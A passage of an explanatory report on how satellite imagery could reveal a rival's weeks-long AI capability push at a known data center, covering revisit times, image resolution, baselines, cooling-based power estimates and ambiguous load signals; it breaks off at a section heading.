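# Watching known AI data centers by satellite: how soon a change can be seen and judged

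## What it means to watch a known AI site from orbit

An AI data center is a building or campus full of the specialized chips that train and run AI models. The largest draw as much power as a small city. They need substations, backup generators and, because nearly all the power ends up as heat, rows of cooling equipment, much of it outdoors. Commercial satellites routinely photograph these sites. One public record, *AI data centers* by the research group Epoch AI, draws on satellite images and permits. In November 2026, Epoch AI also published a report on Huawei's Horinger data center in China. Intelligence agencies presumably have more detailed records.

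Suppose an analyst has a file on the location and layout of a rival's data center, and the rival may begin a dash tomorrow. A dash is a concentrated effort, lasting a few weeks, to reach a dangerous AI capability using chips that are mostly already in place. The analyst's government needs to know how many days would pass before satellites revealed the dash. The answer depends on how quickly usable images arrive and whether the outside of a finished building changes when the work inside does.

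### Finding a site, watching it grow, watching it run

Most proposals for international AI agreements would use satellites to find undeclared data centers rather than to watch known ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight such proposals by purpose. Satellite surveillance appears in six of the eight, and the paper classes it as a way to detect hidden capacity. It works well for sites above about 10 megawatts but may fail for smaller ones. For data centers already under supervision, the proposals rely on inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and monitoring devices on or beside the chips. An analyst who watches a rival's site without its consent has none of these and must rely on pictures of the roof and yard.

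*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes accounting for how known data centers use their chips from making sure that no hidden data centers exist. It lists satellite images among the "less robust" supplements to its six main methods, which include network taps, power sensors and whistleblower programs.

Construction is much easier to follow. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* traces a planned 100-megawatt site at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, through eight images from May 2024 to November 2025. On April 21, 2025, the developer, Khazna, announced that the steel structures were complete. But an image from April 3 shows a building whose foundations still had large gaps, and the steel seems to have neared completion only around August. Infrequent images were enough to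 catch this discrepancy. The longest interval between consecutive images was 164 days, enough time for five consecutive four-week dashes.

A data center usually takes 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, so a picture every month or two is enough during construction. Once the site is operating, there is far less to see. According to the federation's report, the only visible signs of activity may be parked vehicles, which indicate little more than that staff are probably there. The report concludes that daylight images are better suited to monitoring construction than ongoing activity. They are therefore poorly suited to monitoring the dash, which is short and happens in a building that is already finished.

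### Why a few days matter

A slow warning matters mainly if states intend to act on it, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that they will. In its account, a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate its rivals. The rivals know this, so they would sabotage the project before it got that far, starting with cyberattacks and using missiles if nothing else worked. Because every state can expect such sabotage, each has a reason not to seek that control. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

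MAIM's name echoes nuclear deterrence, but a nuclear power can retaliate after an attack, while sabotage under MAIM has to come before the rival's project succeeds. A warning that arrives afterwards is useless. Hendrycks and colleagues regard a large AI site as easy to observe by satellite, and they are right about the building. But under their scheme, states must also tell a dangerous project from acceptable use, which a photograph of the building does not show, so that nobody attacks a data center that merely runs consumer services.

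Critics question the assumption that rivals will notice in time. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that progress may come in spurts too quick for rivals to observe. A state might then miss the decisive step, or it might be alarmed by something harmless and strike first. David Abecassis makes a similar point in *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. He thinks the gap between acceptable work, such as autonomous software development, and a decisive advantage could be so small that the necessary monitoring and response seem "practically unattainable".

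In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that the dangerous phase would last months to years in most projections, rather than the days to weeks Abecassis fears. They add that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their deterrence scheme.

Both sides are forecasting, and how much a satellite can help depends on which forecast is right. If the dangerous phase lasts a year, a ten-day wait for a warning matters very little. If it lasts four weeks, ten days is more than a third of the time, and the government still has to decide what to do and then do it. If it lasts three days, the pictures will probably come too late, however much is spent on them. The shorter periods may matter even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right, because their estimate of months to years covers the whole period from fully automated AI research to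 superintelligence. A rival that wanted one particular capability, such as a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal (Abecassis's example), might get there sooner.

### How often a satellite comes by

Satellites that take sharp pictures fly low. At an altitude of about 705 kilometers, a satellite circles the Earth in roughly 99 minutes, according to NASA's *Catalog of Earth Satellite Orbits*. In that time, the Earth's rotation carries a point on the equator about 2,750 kilometers east, so the satellite's next track crosses the equator that far west of its last one. A place directly below the satellite on one lap is therefore well out of view on the next.

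Many imaging satellites use a Sun-synchronous orbit, a near-polar path that crosses the equator at the same local solar time on every lap. For NASA's Terra satellite, that time is about 10:30 in the morning. The fixed hour keeps the angle of the sunlight nearly constant from day to day, which makes pictures easier to compare, since a shadow that has moved can look like a change on the ground. But a morning satellite never records the site in the late afternoon, and the rival can work out the timetable. Satellites in other low orbits pass at shifting hours. NASA gives the example of a rainfall satellite at 407 kilometers that stays between 65 degrees north and 65 degrees south.

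A polar-orbiting satellite with a wide field of view covers most of the Earth twice a day, once in daylight and once in darkness. Sharp cameras cannot do this because they photograph only a narrow strip. It would take almost 140 strips, each 20 kilometers wide, to fill the gap between two neighboring tracks at the equator. Operators compensate by tilting satellites to look sideways and by flying many at once. The time between two chances to image the same place is the revisit interval, which can describe one satellite or a whole constellation. If a change happens at a random moment, the next chance to image it comes half a revisit interval later on average, and a full interval later at worst.

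A satellite about 36,000 kilometers above the equator circles at the speed of the Earth's rotation, so it stays over one spot and could watch a site continuously. This is how weather satellites can send new pictures every few minutes. But it is about fifty times farther away than a satellite at 705 kilometers. A camera that gives 50-centimeter pixels from the lower orbit would give pixels of about 25 meters from the higher one, and a large data hall would cover only a small patch of them.

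### What one pixel covers

Resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers, so a smaller number means a sharper image. A truck 16 meters long and 2.6 meters wide is a convenient reference for scale.

| Pixel width | The truck in pixels | What an analyst can make out at a data center |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1 or 2 | The outline of the site, cleared ground, large buildings |
| 3 m | 5 in a row | Separate buildings and parking lots; rows of equipment as blocks |
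| 50 cm | 32 by 5 | Substations, backup generators, cooling towers with their large fans |
| 30 cm | 53 by 9 | The same in finer detail; the small fans on air-cooled chillers are at the edge of visibility |

In a free 10-meter image of the Ajman site from October 14, 2024, analysts could trace the perimeter and a dark line inside it. They could tell that somebody had disturbed the ground, but only a sharper image from November showed that the line was the beginning of a paved road.

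Survey satellites photograph wide areas on a regular schedule, so they collect coarse images of a site without anyone requesting them. The sharpest images usually require tasking, which means ordering a satellite to point at a chosen place. The analyst therefore either keeps a standing order on the site or waits for a reason to place one, and that reason may have to come from a much coarser image.

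All of this applies to daylight images, which record reflected sunlight much as an ordinary camera does. They fail at night and under cloud. Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and build an image from the echoes, so they work in the dark and through cloud, though the images take more skill to read. Thermal satellites record the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off. They work at night, but cloud blocks their view.

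Thermal images bear most directly on a data center's use, because the center turns its electricity into heat. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest these images might show whether a site is running. Their pixels are coarser than those of the best daylight cameras. HotSat-2, which the company SatVu launched on March 30, 2026, reaches a resolution of 3.5 meters. The Federation of American Scientists lists thermal and radar images of data centers as subjects for further research, so there is less public evidence on them than on daylight images.

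### From the start of a dash to a judgment

Take an invented data center that can draw 300 megawatts, about as much as the local utility planned to supply to xAI's Colossus site in Memphis. The building is finished, the chips are running, and the analyst has the layout on file. A dash begins there and lasts 28 days. The clock starts when the dash does, which may be well before there is anything to see, and five delays follow one another:

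1. Something on the outside has to change. This could take hours or weeks, and if nothing changes the wait never ends, however many satellites pass.
2. A satellite has to come within range.
3. The view has to be usable, which for a daylight camera means sunlight and a gap in the clouds.
4. The image has to reach the analyst. This delivery time can run from minutes to many hours.
5. The analyst has to compare the image with earlier ones and reach a judgment that someone is willing to report.

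Money eases some of these limits much more than others. A government can buy access to more satellites, pay for faster delivery and keep analysts on call through the night. It cannot change how the rival's building looks, and it can see through cloud only by switching to radar, which records different things from a daylight camera.

Some made-up numbers show how the delays add up. Suppose the first visible change comes 48 hours into the dash, one satellite passes each day, the sky is clear, delivery takes 6 hours and analysis takes 24. The average wait for the satellite is 12 hours, so the judgment is ready about 90 hours after the dash begins, or just under four days. Three days of cloud would extend that to almost seven days.

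The first image will often only raise a suspicion. An attack on a harmless data center could have serious consequences, so few analysts would want to report a dash based on one odd image. A second image requires another pass, delivery and round of analysis, which adds 42 hours at the same rates even if the sky stays clear. The judgment then comes eight and a half days after the dash starts, when 30 percent of it is over.

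## Recording how a finished site normally looks

Before a dash begins, the analyst needs a baseline to compare new images with, meaning a record of how the site looks and varies in normal operation. If the first sharp picture of a yard arrives on the third day of a dash, the analyst can't tell whether the six trucks beside the substation are new or come every week.

Archived satellite images can supply part of the record of how a site normally looks. Old daylight images are easier to obtain than new ones, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and those taken during construction stay useful after the building is finished because they show the floor before the roof hides it. An image of the bare foundations may show where the racks (the cabinets that hold the chips) will stand.

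### The parts of a site

A data hall by itself looks much like a warehouse. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group compiles its public record, lists three features that together tell them apart: outdoor cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. The table below adds the other parts worth marking on a first image. Epoch AI has measured the land area of three large campuses on free survey images. For nearly everything else, the federation advises pixels of 50 centimeters or less.

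| Part | How it looks from above | Pixel width needed | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data hall | The largest building, usually with a flat, pale roof | 10 m for the outline, 50 cm for detail | Resembles a warehouse, though a warehouse has little around it except trucks and loading areas |
| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few large, round fan openings | 50 cm | Some air-cooled equipment looks similar |
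| Air-cooled chillers | Boxes in rows with many small fans on top | 50 cm for the boxes, 30 cm or less for the fans | A blurred image spoils the fan count |
| Backup generators | Thin rectangles without fans, evenly spaced along the hall | 50 cm | Resemble shipping containers |
| Gas turbines | Larger units in rows, with round exhaust stacks | 50 cm | Many sites have none, because their power plant is elsewhere |
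| Substation | A gray open lot with transformers and steel frames | 50 cm | Often indoors in China and in hot, dry countries; may serve a neighbor |
| Parking lot | Vehicles in lines | 50 cm | Building crews park there too |

Chillers remove heat from the liquid that circulates through the halls. An air-cooled chiller blows that heat away with its own fans, so it has to stand outdoors. A water-cooled chiller usually stands indoors, out of sight, and passes its heat to a cooling tower, which releases it into the air.

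The federation's 2026 study used Ajman as its construction case. Its other case used an image of xAI's Colossus from October 19, 2025, to practice identifying the parts of a running site. Colossus holds about 200,000 AI chips and has cooling towers, air-cooled chillers and three substations. The study estimated the third substation's capacity from its size. It was about as large as one that the local utility had put at 150 megawatts, so it could probably supply 150 as well. The utility's announcement gave the same figure for the third substation, although the one used for comparison turned out to deliver 142.

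### From fans to megawatts

The power a data center uses ends up as heat, so the operator has to install enough cooling equipment to remove it. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain calls cooling "a very useful clue for figuring out the power consumption". More precisely, the cooling equipment indicates how much power the site could consume.

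The analyst first identifies the type of cooling, then counts the units and the fans on each. Epoch AI has fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and the model converts features such as the number and diameter of the fans into a cooling capacity per unit. Two formulas do the rest:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

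Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the most power the computing equipment can draw. The cooling system also has to remove heat from power supplies and lighting, so the first formula divides by an overhead slightly above 1. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the power capacity of the whole facility divided by that of its computing equipment. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

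One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From these figures, the model estimates a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 per tower. A permit document lists the capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which is about 212 megawatts using standard conversions, so the estimate from the image was within one percent.

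Estimating IT power from cooling capacity is less certain. With an overhead between 1 and 1.2, the formula would give that building 175 to 210 megawatts of IT power. Yet Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* file, which also draws on regulatory filings and chip availability, lists 79 megawatts for each building. The building can apparently remove more than twice as much heat as its computers can produce. Spare towers, or room for later chips that draw more power, might explain some of the difference.

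Epoch AI estimates that 80 percent of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If an analyst applied the method to the example site and got 300 megawatts, with the same error there would be an 80 percent chance that the true capacity was between about 214 and 420 megawatts. Epoch AI checks the model partly against data it used to tune it, so errors could be larger for unfamiliar equipment.

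Misidentifying equipment is worse than miscounting it. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and the model estimated 1.5 gigawatts. The researchers caught the mistake because that figure was implausible for a building of its size, but they might not have caught one that turned 200 megawatts into 300. The model does not cover Amazon's standard data centers, which can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious fans outside.

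Epoch AI guards against such errors by comparing sources. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, it had six estimates, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building. Some came from reports of the site's power capacity and others from its chips or cooling equipment. Epoch settled on 147 megawatts. An analyst watching a secretive rival would have fewer documents to compare.

Even a perfect estimate would measure a site's capacity, not its load, which is the power it is drawing at a given moment. The example site has the same number of chillers whether it is drawing 150 megawatts or 290. An analyst can count the fans, as the federation notes, but cannot determine how fast they turn. At most, an image may hint that they are turning. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* image log mentions color artifacts on a few fans of one building. These could come from spinning blades, because some satellite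 cameras record different colors a fraction of a second apart, which leaves colored fringes on moving objects.

In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of AI computing power, because the number of chips, their type and the power they consume are hard to extract from a picture. The Federation of American Scientists replies that daylight images cannot show chips but can confirm what a company has built and support broad estimates of capacity. Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus support this claim, but the range was wide, from about 200 to 500 megawatts against a published figure of 300. The doubt about power consumption matters most to an analyst waiting for a dash, and the federation's reply does not resolve it.

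### The turbines at Colossus

Gas turbines are easier to follow than load, because each one is large enough to count and a company can truck them in or out within weeks. US congressman Frank Pallone (2026) wrote in a letter to Elon Musk, whose company owns Colossus, that at least 16 turbines were at the site by June 12, 2024, one week after local officials announced the project.

By the following spring there were 35 turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit that was fighting them, published the count in *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* (2025), based on photographs taken on a chartered flight. It put their combined capacity at 422 megawatts. The federation's study compares the 35 with permits for 15, which it dates to 2024. But according to the center's timeline, *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, xAI applied for permits for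 15 in January 2025 and the county did not approve them until July 2. If those dates are right, xAI had no permit for any of the 35 when they were photographed.

Memphis's mayor said that only 15 of them were running. The center commissioned a second flight with a thermal camera, which could show how many were running when a daylight photograph could not. The April 24 images showed more than 30 in operation.

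Analysts can also count turbines in satellite images. An image from July 1, 2025, showed at least 24 turbines still on the site, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). The federation's image from October showed 12.

In 16 months, the number of visible turbines rose from at least 16 to 35, then fell to 12 after public complaints and a legal threat. An analyst with only one old image on file could have mistaken either change for something more sinister. The count is also a poor guide to capacity, because Pallone gives 105 megawatts for the first 16 turbines, or less than 7 megawatts each, while the 35 averaged 12 megawatts each.

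A data center's equipment may stand outside its fence. For its second Memphis data center, Colossus 2, xAI trucked 27 turbines to Southaven, across the state line in Mississippi. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities* describes them running on the trailers that had brought them, with a combined capacity of nearly 500 megawatts. A baseline limited to the campus would have missed all of them, so baselines should also cover nearby power plants and any empty land with a power line to the site.

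### Sites that are not on file

A baseline helps only with sites that have already been found. Koopmanschap and Barten give a limit of about 10 megawatts for finding unknown sites by satellite, and this limit also comes from the cooling. Large cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. An AI facility of 10 megawatts can fit into about 2,000 square meters, and a row of towers stands out on a building that small, because only about 3 percent of US commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A 1-megawatt facility is harder to spot because it needs only the kind of chiller that hospitals and hotels have, and a 100-kilowatt facility fits in a 12-meter container.

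The 10-megawatt figure comes from one experiment, in which Joshua Clymer's image classifier detected every data center above that size and missed all four smaller ones. The largest of those four drew 3.2 megawatts, so the experiment did not test the range between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may also do better than this one open project.

Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips need about 6 megawatts, which would put them below the limit. A rival that could link several such clusters might run part of a dash on them while the large, known site still looked normal.

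### A year of dated images

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that data centers draw power steadily around the clock. Much of the normal variation visible from outside has other causes. Cooling equipment works harder on hot summer days, and staff come and go with shifts, weekends and holidays. Shadows lengthen in winter, and the vegetation around the site changes color. Janosov, in *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, controls for the season when comparing satellite images. The analyst should do the same by comparing a July image with one from the previous July, which requires at least a full year of images.

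Building work is harder to allow for because it has no regular schedule. At Omaha, Google's first building probably opened in April 2024, the second that November and the third in June 2026. While the first two were running, crews roofed the third, installed its generators and cooling towers, cleared more land and laid out a new parking lot. Epoch AI expects two more buildings by mid-2028. An analyst could infer very little from fifty extra cars or a delivery of electrical equipment there, but more at a site where nothing had changed for a year.

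The opening dates are partly guesses. Epoch AI dates the first building's opening to six months after its roof was complete, when the surrounding equipment appeared finished. Analysts should record inferences like this separately from what an image shows, or a later reader may mistake a guess for an observation.

By August 2026, Epoch AI had public files on 75 campuses. Its Omaha file has five high-resolution images, enough to follow construction but far too few to learn what is normal. Suppose that routine maintenance fills the example site's yard with trucks on one day in twenty. With one image a month for a year, the analyst has a 54 percent chance of never seeing this, and a later image of the trucks could look like the start of a dash. With 60 images on unrelated days, the chance falls to about 5 percent. At the federation's prices of several hundred to several thousand dollars an image,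 60 would cost tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, which a government could easily afford.

The file should list each image's date, local time, satellite and viewing angle, so that the analyst can compare pictures taken under similar conditions. It should also hold a separate series of images from every sensor the analyst might need later, including thermal cameras. The analyst can't rely on archives for these, because a satellite that takes close-ups only to order will have none of a site that nobody ordered. If cloud covers the example site on the first day of a dash and the analyst turns to radar for the first time, there will be no earlier radar image for comparison. The analyst must then wait for a second one to see whether anything is changing, which uses up part of the 28 days.

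## What a weeks-long dash would change on the outside

With a baseline on file, the analyst still has to know which changes to look for. A dash could alter the example site in six ways:

1. Chips already running at full load move from serving customers to training or research.
2. A partly used site goes to full load.
3. The operator switches on a finished but idle hall.
4. Crews add turbines, generators or chillers.
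5. New chips arrive by truck.
6. More staff come in, or guards or air defenses appear.

A rival could carry out a dash without new equipment, deliveries or guards, yet those are the changes that are easiest to photograph.

### How busy AI data centers normally are

The load a dash can add to a site depends on how much capacity was free beforehand, which few operators publish. The most detailed public record comes from the Chinese cloud company Alibaba and covers 185 days of activity on 155,410 AI chips in 17 clusters. The record has no electricity readings, so Li (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Flexibility*, used a model to estimate hourly power from it. The fleet's estimated demand averaged 55.8 megawatts, which is 82 percent of demand in its peak hour.

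Even that figure understates how busy the chips were, because the average includes the early months, when the fleet was smaller. The fleet's demand grew by 39 percent over the six months, in steps as capacity came online. In the last week it averaged 64.3 megawatts, about 94 percent of the peak.

A site's peak hourly power use can be well below what its equipment could draw. Operators typically contract with utilities for the theoretical maximum, according to *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), and average use is lower. A site can therefore be fully busy and leave part of its power connection unused.

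Other utilization figures vary widely. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that chip utilization during training is often close to 80 percent. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) assumes 20 to 40 percent for chips that serve users. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) simulates a training site at 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent.

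A chip can draw a good deal of power even at low utilization, because a chip generating text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory and keeps drawing power while it waits. Li's model therefore assumes that chips serving users draw at least 43 percent of their rated power, however little arithmetic they do. Even when its chips sit idle, a facility draws 20 to 25 percent of its full load, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*.

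The worked example below starts at 210 megawatts, which is 70 percent of 300. This is plausible, but it probably leaves more room for a visible rise than a busy commercial site would have.

### When full chips change jobs

Suppose instead that the site is already drawing 285 megawatts for customers, and the operator switches all its chips to a secret research project overnight. The next day the site still draws 285 megawatts. The chips give off as much heat as before, and the same chillers remove it. Researchers can start the work from an office in another city, so nobody has to drive to the site.

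Training draws power in a different pattern from serving. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute at the same time, pause to exchange results, then compute again. During the pauses, a chip's draw can fall from near its maximum to near idle. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that the draw of Nvidia's H100 drops by 80 percent almost instantly. Because the chips pause together, the whole building's draw rises and falls too, by tens of megawatts in some cases. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) includes readings from a large production run in which power repeatedly swung between high and low. Serving does not create similar patterns, according to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026).

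These swings are much too fast for a satellite to follow, because each image captures one instant and the next may come a day later. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) gives their frequency as 0.05 to 1 hertz, or one cycle every 1 to 20 seconds. In a year of grid measurements, the US utility Dominion recorded a swing of about 0.40 hertz, or one cycle every 2.5 seconds. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that this swing was first mistaken for a stability problem on the grid.

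The cooling system also smooths out the swings before they reach the outdoor equipment. If the site's chips cut their draw by 50 megawatts for ten seconds, they give off 500 megajoules less heat. In a cooling loop that holds 1,000 cubic meters of water, that changes the water temperature by about 0.12 degrees Celsius. Even a continuous thermal video of the roof would probably show almost no change.

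Grid sensors like Dominion's can record the swings, if a government has access to any near the site. But a smooth load doesn't rule out training, because operators can remove the swings and have good reason to, since large ones can damage generators. Choukse and colleagues built software that gives chips filler calculations whenever their power drops, which slows the main job by less than 5 percent. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a similar program that the company has tested on real training jobs. *EasyRider* proposes smoothing the load with hardware in each rack, so that the power drawn from the grid would change gradually over tens of seconds.

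Scher and Thiergart judged that inspectors would likely find it difficult to tell what chips are doing from their power consumption if a state wanted to mislead them, although temporary access to the code would help. A satellite gives the analyst much less information than a power meter does.

The slower rhythm of customer use might be more useful. Serving follows the day and the week, while training runs through the night, so a site that stopped growing quieter before dawn could have switched from serving to training. But Alibaba's mixed fleet had a daily swing of only about 6 percent, with a low around 6 a.m. and a high around 5 p.m. by the dataset's clock. At 285 megawatts, that swing is about 17 megawatts. To notice its disappearance, the analyst would need accurate readings near both times for several days. A satellite that always crosses in midmorning and late evening would miss both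 the low and the high.

The daily swing may be small partly because operators fill quiet hours with other work. Li found that when one type of work in an Alibaba cluster used less power, other types tended to use more, which is consistent with a scheduler dividing a fixed number of chips among them. A site run this way already has little daily swing, so a dash could reduce it only slightly.

### What the chips might be doing

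A dash need not include a long lockstep training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that AI companies use most of their research computing for other work, including experiments of various sizes, synthetic data and models they never release. A rival in a hurry might spend four weeks on hundreds of such jobs. Because the jobs would start and stop at different times, their swings would partly cancel out.

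Some training also closely resembles serving. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that score well, and most of the computing goes into generating the attempts. Microsoft AI (2026) used 4,864 chips for the largest such job behind its MAI-Thinking-1 model. Of these, 4,096 generated answers, much as they would for customers, and 768 updated the model. If a rival moved a serving cluster to this kind of work with the same split, 84 percent of the chips would go on doing nearly the same thing.

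The switch could still show up as extra heat from the site. Chips that are fully booked for serving may draw well below their rated power, as Li's model assumes, whereas conventional training pushes them close to it. Moving them to conventional training would then raise the site's load, and with it the heat an analyst could look for. The rise would probably be much smaller with reinforcement learning.

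The switch itself can be quick. Alibaba's record includes 77.8 million stretches of work, or about 420,000 a day, so its software was constantly reassigning chips between jobs. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) describes power rising by tens to hundreds of megawatts per second when a large job starts. A running job may first have to save its progress, and the new one has to load its model and data. None of these sources gives a time for converting a whole site, but hours seem more likely than weeks if the software is ready.

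The operator also has to take the chips away from whoever is using them. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and data center industry, reported in July 2026 that Elon Musk's SpaceXAI was selling Anthropic and Google $26 billion worth of chip use a year. If a company like that took back its chips for a dash, its customers would know within minutes, and their complaints might be a better warning than any image, because the building would look the same. Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a data center sometimes can't determine who uses it and how much of it they use.

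### Four weeks of full load is normal

Even an analyst who established that a site was training at full load would have learned little, because companies do this for months at a time. According to Lee (2025), *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 90 to 100 days to train. A 28-day dash is less than a third of that.

Training runs have grown longer by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's data on 38 leading language models. Epoch AI expects the growth to stop at around nine months, which the trend would reach in about 2027, because a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later with improved chips and methods. A site could therefore run at full capacity for nine months for entirely commercial reasons.

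A developer can do a lot of training in four weeks. Lee calculated in December 2025 that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month, or about 21 in 28 days. Current frontier models need far more computing than GPT-4 did, but not all capable models take months to train. Microsoft completed the main training phase of the base model for MAI-Thinking-1 in about three weeks on 8,192 chips. A rival could also take a model it already had and train it further in one dangerous skill.

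### A rise of 75 megawatts

The dash raises the site's power draw from 210 megawatts (70 percent of its capacity) to 285 megawatts (95 percent). The extra 75 megawatts gives the cooling system 36 percent more heat to remove. More fans run, or the same fans run faster, and the air leaving them may be warmer. Cooling towers evaporate more water, and the transformers in the substation warm up. If the site has its own gas turbines, more of them may have to run.

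The chips could add the 75 megawatts in seconds, although a utility may require a slower increase. The heat should reach the outdoor equipment within minutes, and temperatures there should settle within hours. The first of the analyst's five delays, the wait for something outside to change, is therefore short. But the change is spread over every cooling unit on the site, so no single unit looks very different. Whether a thermal sensor can measure 75 megawatts from orbit is a separate question.

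Weather can produce a similar change. Suppose the site's computing equipment draws a constant 200 megawatts. On a cool day the whole site draws 1.2 times as much, or 240 megawatts. On a hot day the chillers work harder and the site draws 1.35 times as much, or 270 megawatts, an increase of 30 megawatts with no change in computing.

The rise from the dash is two and a half times as large, but the weather and the site's starting load can shrink that margin. If a hot week ends as the dash begins, cooling needs fall while computing rises, and the net change could be about 45 megawatts. If the site was already running at 82 percent, going to 95 percent adds only 39 megawatts. If both happen, the rise almost disappears. The daily cycle, at Alibaba's 6 percent, would account for another 13 megawatts at a site drawing 210. The analyst can correct for some of this by comparing readings from the same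 hour on days of similar temperature.

The size of the weather effect depends on the cooling system. Epoch AI reports that Google's data centers used 1.09 times the energy of their computing equipment on average in 2025. At that ratio, 200 megawatts of computing would need 18 megawatts for everything else, so the weather could hardly cause a 30-megawatt swing. The average for data centers of 30 megawatts or more is 1.44, which makes such a swing much more plausible. At a site with too little cooling, hot weather might even lower the load. SemiAnalysis suggested in 2025 that Meta might have to shut down work in its quickly built data halls on the hottest summer days.

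A dash might also need much less than 75 megawatts. Microsoft AI's largest reinforcement learning job used 4,864 chips. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, and we multiply by Epoch AI's factor of 1.74 to include the servers and other computing equipment, the job needed about 12 megawatts. That is less than the example site's daily cycle. A rival trying for a single capability could run several such jobs at once and still add less to the load than a heat wave does.

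Even a clear rise of 75 megawatts has many innocent explanations, such as a popular new product, a large new tenant or an ordinary training run. Growth like that of Alibaba's fleet would take the example site from 210 to 292 megawatts, slightly more than the dash would, but over six months. The speed of the rise is therefore more informative than its size. A jump within one day at a site that had been steady for a year deserves attention, but a new tenant could also cause one. If the load fell back after four weeks, a dash would seem more likely, but by then the warning would be useless.

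### Switching on an idle hall

Suppose a quarter of the example site's capacity, 75 megawatts, is in a finished hall that nobody is using. If the chips inside are switched off, starting them adds as much as 75 megawatts. If they are idling at 20 to 25 percent of full load, the hall already draws 15 to 19 megawatts, so the increase is 56 to 60 megawatts.

This is about the same amount of heat as in the previous example, but it comes from one building. Its cooling units go from cold or nearly cold to full use while the units next door stay as they were. The neighboring halls serve as a control because hot weather would warm the equipment on all the halls, while a dash in the idle hall warms only the equipment on that hall. The analyst can therefore notice the change without accurately measuring the site's total load.

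The first signs could appear within hours if crews have already tested the hall. Otherwise, testing the power and cooling might take much of the 28 days, and more cars may be parked outside during that work. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images and video from drones to determine when a data center starts operating, which suggests that ordinary satellite images often leave the date uncertain.

Every new hall has to start up, whether or not there is a dash. Large data centers open in stages over months or years, so a hall that warms up soon after completion is probably following its construction schedule. The heat may also come from electric heaters that engineers use to test the cooling system before the chips arrive. Warming is stronger evidence of a dash at a hall that has stood complete and cold for a year, particularly if the operator had announced no plans for it. Even then, the hall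 may only have been waiting for chips or a grid connection.

### New equipment in the yard

New turbines, generators and chillers are the easiest changes to see because they stand outdoors for weeks and look much the same in every image. If each turbine supplies about 12 megawatts, as at Colossus in 2025, a rival would need seven to add 75 megawatts. Removing the resulting heat would take three cooling towers as large as those at Google's Omaha site.

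Most permanent electrical equipment takes far too long to build during a weeks-long dash. Li estimates that preparing a large campus takes roughly two years, and that its substations and transmission lines take five to ten. Equipment that arrives on trailers can be installed faster. The first turbines at Colossus were standing within a week of its announcement, though connecting and testing them would have taken longer. Meta's quickly built halls use prefabricated power and cooling modules. A rival with turbines in storage and a gas pipeline nearby could plausibly add power in the first week or two of a dash.

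A weeks-long dash would seldom require new equipment outside the buildings. The example site has 90 megawatts to spare, and a site whose power supply matches its chips can run them all without adding anything. New equipment makes sense mainly where chips have arrived faster than power, or where the cooling cannot cope with summer heat. A rival that feared a cyberattack on its electricity supply might also want more backup generators. SemiAnalysis found no diesel generators at Meta's quickly built halls, so some sites have no such backup.

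The innocent explanations for these changes are much the same as the reasons for a dash. Companies add turbines because grid connections are slow, as xAI did. They also rent chillers in heat waves and replace generators that fail. Construction at an unfinished campus brings all of this equipment anyway.

### Chips on trucks

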